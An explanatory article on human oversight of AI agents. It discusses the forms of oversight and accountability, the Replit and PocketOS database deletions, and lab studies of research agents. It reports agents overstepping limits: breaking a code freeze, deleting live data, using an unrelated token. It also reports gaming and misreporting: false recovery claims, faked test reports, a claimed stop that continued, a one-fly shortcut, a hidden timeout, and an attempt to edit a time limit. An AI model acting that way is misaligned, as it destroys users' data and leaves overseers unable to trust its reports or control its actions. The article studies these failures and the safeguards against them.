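# Human oversight of AI agents across sectors, in data handling and in decisions that depend on the situation

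## AI agents and the ways people supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps towards it and carries them out through software tools or machines. Companies and public bodies now let agents change databases, analyse research data, renew prescriptions, move money, drive cars and deal with customers. Agents sometimes make mistakes, and somebody then has to take over and answer for the result. Human oversight means supervising an AI system so that people can notice, stop or correct its failures. The arrangements differ greatly between sectors, and it is often unclear whether they give supervisors a real chance to prevent harm or only make them share the blame for it.

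### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a customer orders a toaster and receives a kettle. A chatbot answers the customer's message by explaining the returns policy and perhaps linking to a form. A refund agent opens the order, compares the item sent with the item bought, checks the shop's policy, decides whether the customer qualifies and, if so, instructs the payment system to return the money. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff*, a trade-press article on customer service, describes risk increasing as a system goes from answering a question to looking inside an account to changing something in it.

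Such agents are already on sale. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a product that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing company, announced on 30 November 2026. When a customer reports receiving the wrong item, the agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. It passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company has set or the case calls for human judgement.

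The language model is only one part of such a product. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write the whole arrangement as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and permissions), E the environment in which it acts, and U the person or organisation that delegates the task. For the refund agent, H includes the refund limit and the connection to the payment system, E is the shop's live orders and accounts, and U is the shop. The shop is also the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts an agent to use, as distinct from the developer that built it. The customer appears nowhere in the formula. Zhu and Cai leave affected people out on purpose: they may suffer the consequences without having delegated anything, and so they need their own ways to learn of a decision, contest it and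 obtain a remedy.

By late 2026, agents can also use ordinary office software. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model of that name, lists tasks such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software.

### Why agents mishandle cases

Some errors happen because the agent lacks relevant facts. The order system may show a parcel as delivered while the customer's photograph of a smashed toaster is in an email inbox that the agent cannot open. A more capable model will reason better about the order record, but it still won't have the photograph unless the agent requests it.

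Instructions can also be incomplete. A manager who tells an agent to refund customers "who have waited too long" probably has a number of days in mind, and perhaps an exception for pre-orders, but has written down neither. Zhu and Cai point out that an action can succeed technically and still violate an institution's policy or a preference the user never stated. In longer tasks, the plan may not match the goal, or the agent may not follow the plan.

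Unfamiliar situations are a third source of error. The Dutch consumers' association, Consumentenbond, asked more than 10,000 panel members about company chatbots. *Chatbots helpen klanten vaak niet verder* reports that 71.2% had received no answer or help, and that conversations stalled mainly on non-standard questions. The survey covered chatbots, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often current agents fail, but other systems also have trouble with unusual questions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI developer Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop in 2025. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost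 over $1,000 and gave away a games console. Models have improved since, but a deployer still cannot assume that good results with one group of users will carry over to another.

Agents also misuse their tools. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "tool hallucination", in which an agent makes up a tool, calls a real one with the wrong values or misreports what the tool returned. A refund agent might send the right sum against the wrong order number, and the payment system will accept it because the number is valid. If the connection drops and the agent tries again, the customer may get the money twice. Zhu and Cai describe a subtler problem they call composition, in which actions that are permissible individually add up to something that is not. If the limit is £100 per refund, ten refunds of £90 to the same account will all pass the check.

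Even a rare error matters when an agent repeats a task all day. If an agent handles each case correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it handles k cases in a row correctly with probability p^k. An agent that processes each refund correctly with 95% probability has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting twenty in a row right. Zhu and Cai add that errors with a common cause, or changes in the agent's surroundings, can make reliability worse than this.

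### Three reasons for keeping a person involved

One reason to have a person check an agent's decisions is that the person may do better. A clerk can open the inbox, telephone the warehouse or recognise an odd case from last year. This reason depends on how their error rates compare, and it weakens as agents improve. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refunds and gets 8 wrong. A clerk then checks every decision, catches half of the errors, and mistakenly overturns 1% of the 992 correct decisions. That leaves about 14 wrong decisions, more than if nobody had checked. If the agent had got 100 wrong, the same clerk would have brought the number down to 59.

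The second reason is that the affected person may have a claim to a human decision, whatever the error rates. The Dutch regulators for consumers and markets and for personal data published draft guidance on customer-service chatbots on 30 November 2026. According to *Vastgelopen in de chatbot*, a Dutch news article from Welingelichte Kringen, the regulators want customers always to be able to reach an employee, and want questions about illness, debt, death or divorce to go straight to a person. The draft is not binding, though it builds on existing law. It also concerns contact with a person, which is less than a decision by one, since an employee may read out the system's refusal without having the power to change it.

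Many customers with a delayed parcel probably ask for a human mainly because they expect a machine to misunderstand them, so better agents would make these requests less common. But a widow disputing a charge on her late husband's account may want a person to hear her and make a decision that person is prepared to defend, even if an agent would have reached the same result.

Someone must also answer for the outcome. However accurate an agent is, it has no money to pay compensation and no job or licence to lose. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom. Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), states that a company is responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. But this third reason does not require a clerk to inspect every refund, because a manager can answer for how the whole process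 runs if they have the authority to change it.

### The forms of oversight

Under prior approval, a person must agree before the agent acts. For example, the refund agent prepares a payment and a clerk releases it. Many people call this "human in the loop", although Mitchell and colleagues use that phrase more broadly to include people who give feedback or label data. Prior approval can stop a harm before it happens, but only if the clerk examines the request. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Zhu and Cai add that a request may be too technical or may arrive after the meaningful decision has been made. They also say that asking for confirmation of every action can remove the benefit of having an agent.

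Supervision by exception, often called "human on the loop", lets the agent act by itself while a person stands ready to step in. The refund agent pays ordinary claims, and a supervisor intervenes if, for example, refunds on one model of toaster triple within an hour. This depends on a signal that the supervisor can see and understand in time, and a low, steady rate of wrongly refused claims would not produce one.

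In escalation, the agent, or a rule built around it, hands a case to a person. The AWS product does this when a refund exceeds a limit or a case "requires human judgement". The first trigger is more dependable because ordinary software can compare the refund with the limit and block the payment, whatever the model has concluded. If the agent decides which cases need human judgement, it may keep the ones it misunderstands. The Dutch regulators' draft offers a partial solution. According to ID.nl's *Chatbots bij de klantenservice*, the draft says organisations should decide in advance which questions employees would handle better. Software must still recognise the subject of a question, but the agent doesn't have to assess its own competence.

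An employee who takes over a case also needs its context. TechTarget recommends sending the transcript, the account history, the actions the agent has already taken and the reason for the handover, so that the customer need not start again. The deployer's incentives also affect which cases reach staff. Wheatley reports that AWS's new evaluation tools help companies find agents that hand too many cases to staff. Some of those handovers are surely needless, but a company that counts all of them as failures will end up with an agent that keeps cases it should have passed on.

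In later review, a person checks all or a sample of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. An auditor might read 50 of the week's 2,000 refund decisions every Friday. Sampling takes little time and can reveal patterns that no single case shows, but small samples miss rare errors. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no errors is about 60%. An auditor who samples only the refunds the agent paid will also miss customers it wrongly turned away.

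The power to stop a system applies to the agent as a whole. A manager who sees duplicate payments going out can cut the agent's access to the payment system, but this also halts valid refunds and does not recover money already sent. To do this, the manager needs the authority to act without a long consultation and staff who can take over the queue.

An appeal is the form of oversight that the affected person starts. A customer whose claim the agent has refused asks a person to review it, and that person must be able to reverse the refusal. An appeal can bring in facts the agent never had, such as the photograph in the inbox. But appeals catch only the errors that people contest, and people contest fewer of them when they cannot find anyone to contact. Consumentenbond looked at 100 companies and found no telephone number for 23 of them.

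A shop can use all six forms at once. It might require prior approval for payments above £500, escalate suspected fraud, have a supervisor watch as the agent makes the other payments, audit a weekly sample, give the duty manager an off switch and tell every refused customer how to appeal.

### Responsibility and blame

Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, put it right and bear the consequences. Liability is narrower. It is legal responsibility for harm, which a court, tribunal or regulator can enforce. If the refund agent unlawfully refuses a claim, the shop may be liable for the money. Accountability also requires someone to find out why the agent refused, fix the cause and look for other customers in the same position. A shop can satisfy a court by paying one customer without doing any of this. A manager may also owe customers an explanation when no law was broken, such as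 after a week of confusing messages.

*Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, summarises the CMA's position that, under British consumer law, a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions as it would be for an employee's, even if a third party designed or provides the agent.

Inside the business, the person nearest to a decision is often held responsible for it. That person is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. For example, the clerk may confirm the agent's recommendation to refuse a late return, despite seeing from the courier's record that the original parcel arrived late. Expertise does not fully protect against this bias. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which expert users also over-rely on AI.

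The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure without having had the means to prevent it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside; here the person takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. For example, a clerk who had to approve 600 refunds in an eight-hour shift would have 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the screen showed only the agent's summary and the clerk's bonus depended on speed, the clerk's name on a bad refund would be weak evidence that the clerk could have prevented it. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The clerk would also need the relevant facts, the skill to judge them, enough time and permission to disagree.

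### Why one rule does not fit every sector

One difference between errors is whether they can be undone. A shop can pay a wrongly refused refund a week late, and a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file. Nobody can take back private data once strangers have copied it, or reverse a fatal collision. Later review may be enough when mistakes are easy to correct, but when the harm would be permanent, people need to check the action beforehand or set a firm limit on what the agent can do.

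That check is not possible when an agent has to act immediately. A bank can hold an unusual payment for an hour while an employee looks at it, but a driverless car cannot wait for approval to brake. Its supervisors have to rely on safeguards in the vehicle and on help that comes after it has slowed or stopped.

It also matters who is harmed by an agent's errors. A shop whose agent grants too many refunds loses money, so it has a strong reason to find the error. When the agent refuses too many, customers lose money and the shop gains, at least for a while. Internal review is therefore likely to be weakest when errors harm outsiders, which is when appeals and outside regulators matter most.

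The requirements of the European Union's AI Act depend on how a system is used. Most of the substantive duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that agents do not necessarily fall into that class. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

In some sectors the supervisor is a licensed professional. A doctor who reviews an agent's prescription has years of training, a duty to the patient that does not come from the employer, and a licence that can be taken away. A refund clerk has none of these and may find it hard to defy a manager's target. The licence puts the doctor in a stronger position to refuse, but it also makes the doctor an obvious person to blame. It does not give the doctor time to read the case or provide the facts that the agent left out.

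## The company database that an agent deleted at Replit

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit is an American company whose customers create software by describing what they want in ordinary language, a practice known as "vibe coding". Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs who sell software by subscription. He got the data back a day later. In April 2026 an agent with a newer model deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and that time the company's customers suffered too.

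### The deletion and the recovery

Lemkin was enthusiastic about Replit at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes posts in which he calls it addictive and reports spending $607.70 in three and a half days on top of his $25 monthly plan. On 17 July, his eighth day, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting its tests, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

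A code freeze is a period in which nobody may change a system. A programming team can enforce one by revoking everyone's permission to make changes. Replit offered no way to do this, so Lemkin's freeze consisted of written instructions to the agent. SaaStr, in its own account of the incident, counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted the database during the freeze. The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reproduces the agent's replies to his questions, in which it admitted running database commands without permission and wrote that it had "panicked". The agent said the trigger was a set of queries that came back empty. Such explanations are weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain its own action will write something that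 fits the conversation, and the real cause may be different. In the same replies, the agent mentioned "months of work", although Lemkin had been using Replit for nine days.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore a database. Both statements were false. On 19 July Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes him as recovering the data manually, which probably means that he started the rollback himself. On 20 July he tried to impose another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

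Most of these details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The Stack points out that he never published his full prompts, and doubts that a project a few days old counted as "production", the usual term for a live system. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". NDTV reproduces the post, in which Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an internal investigation.

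The agent wrongly responded to empty query results with destructive commands, against an explicit instruction. The commands could damage live data because Replit used the same database for trying out changes, and the agent could write to it. SaaStr admits it had never considered that the test and live databases might be the same. If they had been separate, Lemkin would have lost only some test records through the same mistake.

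SaaStr calls the agent's false advice about recovery a deception. Ignorance explains it at least as well, since Masad said the agent lacked access to Replit's internal documentation. The Stack found that the public quick-start guide already described rollback, including for database changes. Lemkin could have looked it up, and he later told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's account.

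### What Replit changed

Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and the feature was in beta testing by 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's release notes of 1 August (2025) describe giving the agent access to the product documentation and adding a database screen that made it easier to tell the two databases apart. Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025) lists a "Plan mode" for discussing changes without making them. SaaStr welcomed most of this but objected that a planning mode does not enforce a freeze.

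By December 2026 the agent could no longer modify the live database directly. According to Replit's current documentation, it reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's changes to the structure of the test database, such as deleting a column, still reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a temporary copy and waits for the user's approval. If the agent has renamed a column, the user must confirm that it was renamed, or the system deletes its data.

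### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding agent for a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. Crane gives the order of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

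The agent found that some login details did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at the cloud provider Railway. To do so, it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, unaware that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold both the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same place, and the whole sequence took nine seconds.

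Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database. On Saturday morning people came to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the database, but the payment service kept billing them.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that it did so within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. Railway had kept separate disaster backups at another site. Crane had raised the alarm publicly within ten minutes, so he seems to have lost most of the weekend waiting for someone who knew about those backups and could use them.

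The agent later wrote that it had assumed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Its token allowed the deletion, and the two companies disagree about whose fault that was. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes, however, that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

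Such incidents have continued with newer models. In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, explains that the agent ran a tool that empties a disposable "shadow" database before using it, but gave the tool the live database's address. The tool reset all 22 tables, though much of the content was restored from backups and other sources. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 wiped the system drive of a developer, Zach Cook, who recovered about 98% of his files from daily backups. Developers post about disasters but rarely about the thousands of tasks that go well, so these stories cannot show whether the rate of such incidents has fallen, though it may well have.

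### Limiting what the agent can reach

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. To apply this rule, a deployer lists the operations the task involves, creates a credential that permits only those operations, sets it to expire, and keeps every other credential out of the files the agent can open. Lemkin's agent was building and testing an app, which did not require permission to delete live records, and it could not have deleted them if Replit had withheld that permission.

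Crane made the token to manage domains for PocketOS's services. If those included the live service, restricting the token to a single project or environment would still have let the agent delete the live database. The token needed a limit on operations, so that it could change domains but not touch storage, and Crane complains that Railway's tokens had no such setting. Without one, he would have had to keep the token where the agent could not read it. Railway now recommends a connection in which the user logs in through a browser and chooses the projects the agent may see. The tokens for this connection are short-lived and are not stored in a file.

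Separating test and live systems means keeping two databases, letting the agent work in the test database, and moving finished changes to the live one through a controlled release. This would have prevented the loss at Replit. PocketOS already had a staging environment, and the agent was working in it, but a token gave access to both staging and live systems. The credentials have to be separate too, so that an agent that confuses the two systems still can't get into the live one.

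### Approval that the agent cannot skip

Lemkin had told Replit's agent not to make changes without permission, and Crane's agent had rules against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), includes a similar case involving Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. Yue had told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but her inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction. It began deleting her email and stopped only when she switched off the computer.

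Text of this kind influences a model's behaviour but does not block any action. Effective approval steps run in software that the agent does not control. When a command would delete or overwrite live data, the database or the cloud provider pauses it, shows a person what it will affect, and proceeds only after a confirmation the agent cannot supply. Crane suggests that the person confirm by typing the volume's name or replying to a text message. Antipov also recommends a dry run, which lists the effects of a command without carrying it out.

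Such a check would very probably have prevented the Replit deletion, because Lemkin had just forbidden all changes and would have refused. At PocketOS, the outcome would have depended on the wording of the request. Crane would surely have rejected a request to delete the production database with all its backups, but might have approved one that showed only the volume's identification code in the middle of a staging task. Checks also have to be rare enough that approval fatigue doesn't stop people from reading them, and people have to leave them on. Cook had turned off permission checks so that his agent could work for hours without interruption.

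### Recovering the data

Backups determine how much deleted data a company can recover, though they don't prevent the deletion. A useful backup is recent, is stored where the agent's credentials can't reach it, and has been tested by restoring data from it. If a company copies its database every night, it can lose up to a day of bookings. PocketOS would have lost three months of data if it had restored from its own usable copy.

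A backup stored in the same place as the original gives little protection. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) describes an agent that was clearing a test folder and followed 614 links out of it into a developer's real files. It deleted 48,218 of them in 103 seconds and damaged the local version history that could have restored them. Backups can also fail on their own. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that producers of a Swedish television show had to recut a whole season from raw footage after the edit was deleted, because the backup system had failed. A newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent for the deletion, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor".

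Delayed deletion is a cheaper protection. The system hides deleted data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway already waited 48 hours when a customer deleted a volume through its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once until Railway extended the delay to them after the incident. With that delay, Crane could have undone the deletion on Friday afternoon, before any renter reached a counter. It would not have helped Lemkin in the same way, because his agent ran commands inside the database. Recovering deleted rows requires an earlier saved state, which the rollback provided.

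Activity logs record each command, its time, the credential used and the result, and are kept where the agent cannot edit them. They would not have prevented either deletion. At Replit, Lemkin could have checked a log to see which commands had run instead of questioning the agent that ran them. At PocketOS, Crane could have used a log to identify the token immediately and cancel it.

A log can also trigger an alarm, but this helps only when the damage is slow enough for someone to respond, and nine seconds is too short. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) reports a deletion in October 2026 that went on for about 50 minutes. The user noticed and ordered the agent to stop. The agent replied that it had stopped the task, but the deletion continued. The agent then checked that the main folders still existed and concluded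 that nothing was damaged, although the folders were already empty. A reliable stop control has to end the running program or cut off its access without relying on the agent to obey.

### Are these just engineering failures?

Many engineers see nothing new in these incidents. Bradley (2025) argues in *Replit AI* that the risk isn't limited to AI, since a developer with direct access to a live database can also forget which database is open. Amazon made a similar argument after the Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted an AWS cost-tracking system for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and, according to ICAEW, said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. On this view, the remedy is decent access control, and adding a human overseer doesn't help.

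The engineers are mostly right about prevention. Restricted credentials and separate databases work even when nobody is watching. Watching the agents achieved very little. Lemkin was in constant conversation with his agent, and ICAEW writes that Crane was monitoring his agent when it deleted the data, but he could do nothing about it.

But agents make old weaknesses more dangerous. The forgotten token was harmless until an agent went looking for it. A programmer with a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a password and then use it to delete a storage volume. Abdelwahab observes that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift.

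Replit's marketing featured an operations manager with no coding skills. Such a customer cannot be expected to ask whether the preview and the live app share a database, so the company that builds the platform has to engineer the protection and turn it on by default. Replit now does this, which protects even users who have not heard of Lemkin's case.

### What is left for a person

Once the safeguards exist, human oversight shifts from monitoring the agent toward making decisions beforehand. Someone at the organization deploying it has to choose which systems it may access and review that choice when its work changes. A token that was suitable for a script that only changed web domains became unsuitable once an agent could open the file containing it. That change caused no command to fail, so it would not have set off an alarm.

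A company may legitimately need to delete live data, such as an obsolete table or a former customer's records, but an agent without access to that data cannot do it. The person who approves the deletion must know what the data is for and whether anyone still uses it. On Replit, that person is the user who clicks to publish, who may not know what a database column is. The platform can show the user which data will be deleted, but not whether the business still needs it.

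After a failure, a person has to establish what happened from sources other than the agent, and then choose how to recover. Restoring a database to Thursday's state removes Friday's real bookings along with the damage. Someone must decide whether to accept that loss, merge the two versions or keep the service closed until the records agree. At PocketOS this also meant a Saturday of manual work for rental companies that had not chosen to use an agent. Crane could do that work because he knew his customers and had the authority to act for the company, but Railway controlled the offsite copies, and he needed someone there to answer him.

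## Coding agents and research data in a biology laboratory

Restricting an agent's access does not prevent mistakes with the data it needs for its task. A research agent can stay within its permissions, finish without an error message and still calculate its result in a way no scientist would accept. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe such cases from a computational biology laboratory, where researchers use software to analyse data about living things. According to Data & Society (2026), Singh directs a programme at the research institute that published the study, and Passi is a social scientist who also works at Microsoft as a contracted AI researcher.

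### The laboratory and its tests

Biologists and computer scientists at the laboratory test how well agents do ordinary research tasks, such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a results file. The agents include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The team wants to know whether an agent can complete a well-defined task in a way scientists would accept as sound.

To build a test, the team turns a piece of laboratory work into a task with data, written instructions (the prompt) and grading criteria. It runs different agents on the task, repeats the runs, and varies the prompt and the difficulty. Nobody watches the agents continuously, but after a run the researchers examine the output, the logs and the trace (a record of the agent's steps).

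This evidence is narrow. The examples come from one anonymous laboratory and from meetings between October and December 2025, and developers have since released better agents. The cases can show how a mistake gets past a check, but not how common such mistakes are, because Passi and Singh picked cases that illustrate a difficulty and do not report how often each error occurred. The team was also looking for errors, which a scientist with a deadline may not do.

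### From goal to plan to execution

Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan, or when the software around the model carries out the plan. If a biologist asks whether fruit flies move faster under a light, the agent may plan the wrong comparison, or plan the right one and then read the wrong column of data. It may also change the plan halfway through because a file won't open, and leave this out of its summary.

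Passi and Singh cite The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Braun (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which an agent added a 30-second limit to a simulation without being asked. Nine of 20 cases ran out of time, but the agent left this out of its summary, so anyone who read only the summary would have assumed that the result covered all 20.

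A scientific method is a procedure that other researchers accept and can repeat or challenge. Passi and Singh distinguish it from an agent's "working", which the agent makes up and revises as it goes. The working may produce the right number, but a scientist can't defend that number without knowing where it came from. An agent that issues refunds faces a lower standard, since a customer who receives the right sum rarely cares how the agent calculated it.

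### One fly in place of the group

In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved forward when a small light was on and when it was off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame of the experiment's video. The laboratory's rule is to calculate an average for each fly first and then average across the flies, so a fly tracked for 10,000 frames counts the same as one tracked for 1,000.

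The agent skipped the first step and used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the result. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the answer as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

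Suppose five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second with the light on. The group average is 10, which is also the third fly's speed. If the fastest fly had moved at 24 instead of 14, the average would have been 12, but an agent that looked only at the third fly would still have reported 10. Even when the two figures match, the third fly's speed doesn't show whether the others responded to the light.

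Anyone who could read the code could have seen that it used one fly. Recognising that this was unacceptable took some training in how biologists handle repeated measurements, but not much. Deciding to inspect an answer that had already passed was probably harder.

### Labels on the wrong frame

Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (the leg is on the ground) or "swing" (it is moving through the air). The agent starts with the position of the leg tip in each frame, converts positions into velocities and smooths out the noise. It can then label frames below a cutoff velocity, which was 20 on Ryo's graph, as stance and those above it as swing. A second file shows when the fly is walking, and the agent must discard all other frames because a fly also moves its legs when grooming.

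These files can become misaligned. The programming language Python numbers items from 0 and MATLAB from 1, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting the numbering will shift every label by one frame. A swing from frame 10 to frame 14 then appears to run from 11 to 15. The code runs normally and the graph looks plausible.

Ryo's first check is to plot the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines do not, something has already gone wrong. The plot lets a biologist spot a serious error quickly, but it would not reliably reveal a one-frame shift, because the lines would still alternate. Passi and Singh say this shift sometimes happens but do not explain how the team caught a particular instance. A person would need to know how indexing works in the two languages and compare some labels with the original video to find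 one.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Passi and Singh also mention flawed references, meaning errors in the answer a team uses to grade the agent, but they do not work through an example. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) report several examples in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They gave agents seven tasks from the analysis of a fruit-fly experiment and compared the results with scientists' own solutions or with human labels.

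One task was to convert the flies' tracks to a common coordinate system. Agents kept failing on the same recordings, and when the researchers inspected these, they found that the coordinates in the reference answer were flipped. While revising another task, they found a bug in the reference code for calculating angles, as well as mistakes in the scientists' definitions that reviewers had missed in several rounds of peer review.

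Agents consistently failed on two measures of body movement because the researchers had set the permitted error too low. The researchers could see from the repeated failures that something was wrong, but they had to examine the tracks, the code and the grading rule to find the cause. This required people who knew what the flies had done and what the numbers were supposed to represent.

### A prompt that gives away the method

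The team in Passi and Singh's study also debated how much to tell the agents. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task. An agent told to average each fly separately can pass by following that instruction, even if it would not have chosen the right method by itself.

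In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. The maximal prompt cost more because it used more tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model. There was no faulty output to discover, so the team identified the problem by discussing what a pass would prove. This required people who knew which steps a competent scientist would work out without help.

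Horstmann and colleagues had a similar problem when their early prompt for labelling leg movements described an expert's own technique. After they removed that description, the agents tried a wider range of approaches. Too little detail also caused trouble. In a statistical task, the prompt did not define what counted as one sample, so agents combined the data in different ways, some of them valid.

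### Steering, monitoring and auditing

Passi and Singh divide oversight into three practices, according to when they happen. Steering happens before the agent starts. A user can set limits, such as which folders the agent may open and how much computing time it may use, and can guide it by explaining the context or revising the plan. A scientist could have required the agent in the speed task to submit a table of averages for every fly, which would have made its shortcut much easier to see. But users can only steer around errors they anticipate, and spelling out every detail of a method can take away the benefit of delegating the work.

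Monitoring takes place while the agent works, so it can catch an early mistake before later steps build on it. But the user has to follow a stream of technical information while the agent is still acting and perhaps changing its plan. Passi and Singh therefore want developers to highlight a few signs of serious trouble instead of showing a full scrolling log. They give Ryo's leg plot as an example, though a scientist could only use it in time by making the agent pause before it labelled the frames. The laboratory provides little evidence about live monitoring, because the team examined most of its material after the runs.

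Auditing is a form of later review that covers both the agent's result and how it did the work. It exposed the single-fly shortcut, but it can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The researchers asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but its explanation may be wrong, as Lemkin found at Replit. An audit also comes too late if someone has already acted on the result.

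*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found all three practices in interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that code was correct. A biologist who relied on tests in the same way would have accepted the answer based on one fly.

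### Four conditions for effective oversight

According to Passi and Singh, effective oversight requires knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Supervisors need to know what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what counts as good work in their field. They must be able to observe and understand the intermediate steps. Control means being able to restrict the agent's tools and data, forbid certain actions or require confirmation. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or stopping the work before an error causes serious harm.

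Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button would not have helped a scientist who couldn't see that the agent was using only one fly. In the systems that Passi and Singh observed, developers put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. This imbalance can make the user a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

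The laboratory's researchers understood the method, had the traces, wrote the prompts and could throw away a bad run. Even so, the single-fly answer passed its first check. These four conditions make it possible to catch an error, but someone still has to spend time looking for it.

### Recommendations to builders and deployers

Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of an output and see the steps behind it. In the speed task, a user who clicked on the average could have seen that all the data came from one fly. Builders should also provide clear controls for steering, explain what each one does, and adapt the information to the user. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed traces, while a novice may do better with automatic alerts and a simple summary.

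The first recommendation for deployers is to secure, before adopting an agent, the right to obtain logs and commission an independent assessment after an incident. Deployers should count unsound methods and results that nobody can reproduce as incidents, even if no data leaked. They should also decide who may stop an agent, withdraw its credentials or order a rerun, and give those people enough time, training and staff. Oversight should extend beyond the individual user to team reviews and organisation-wide audits and, in high-stakes fields, to outside bodies such as regulators, funders and journals.

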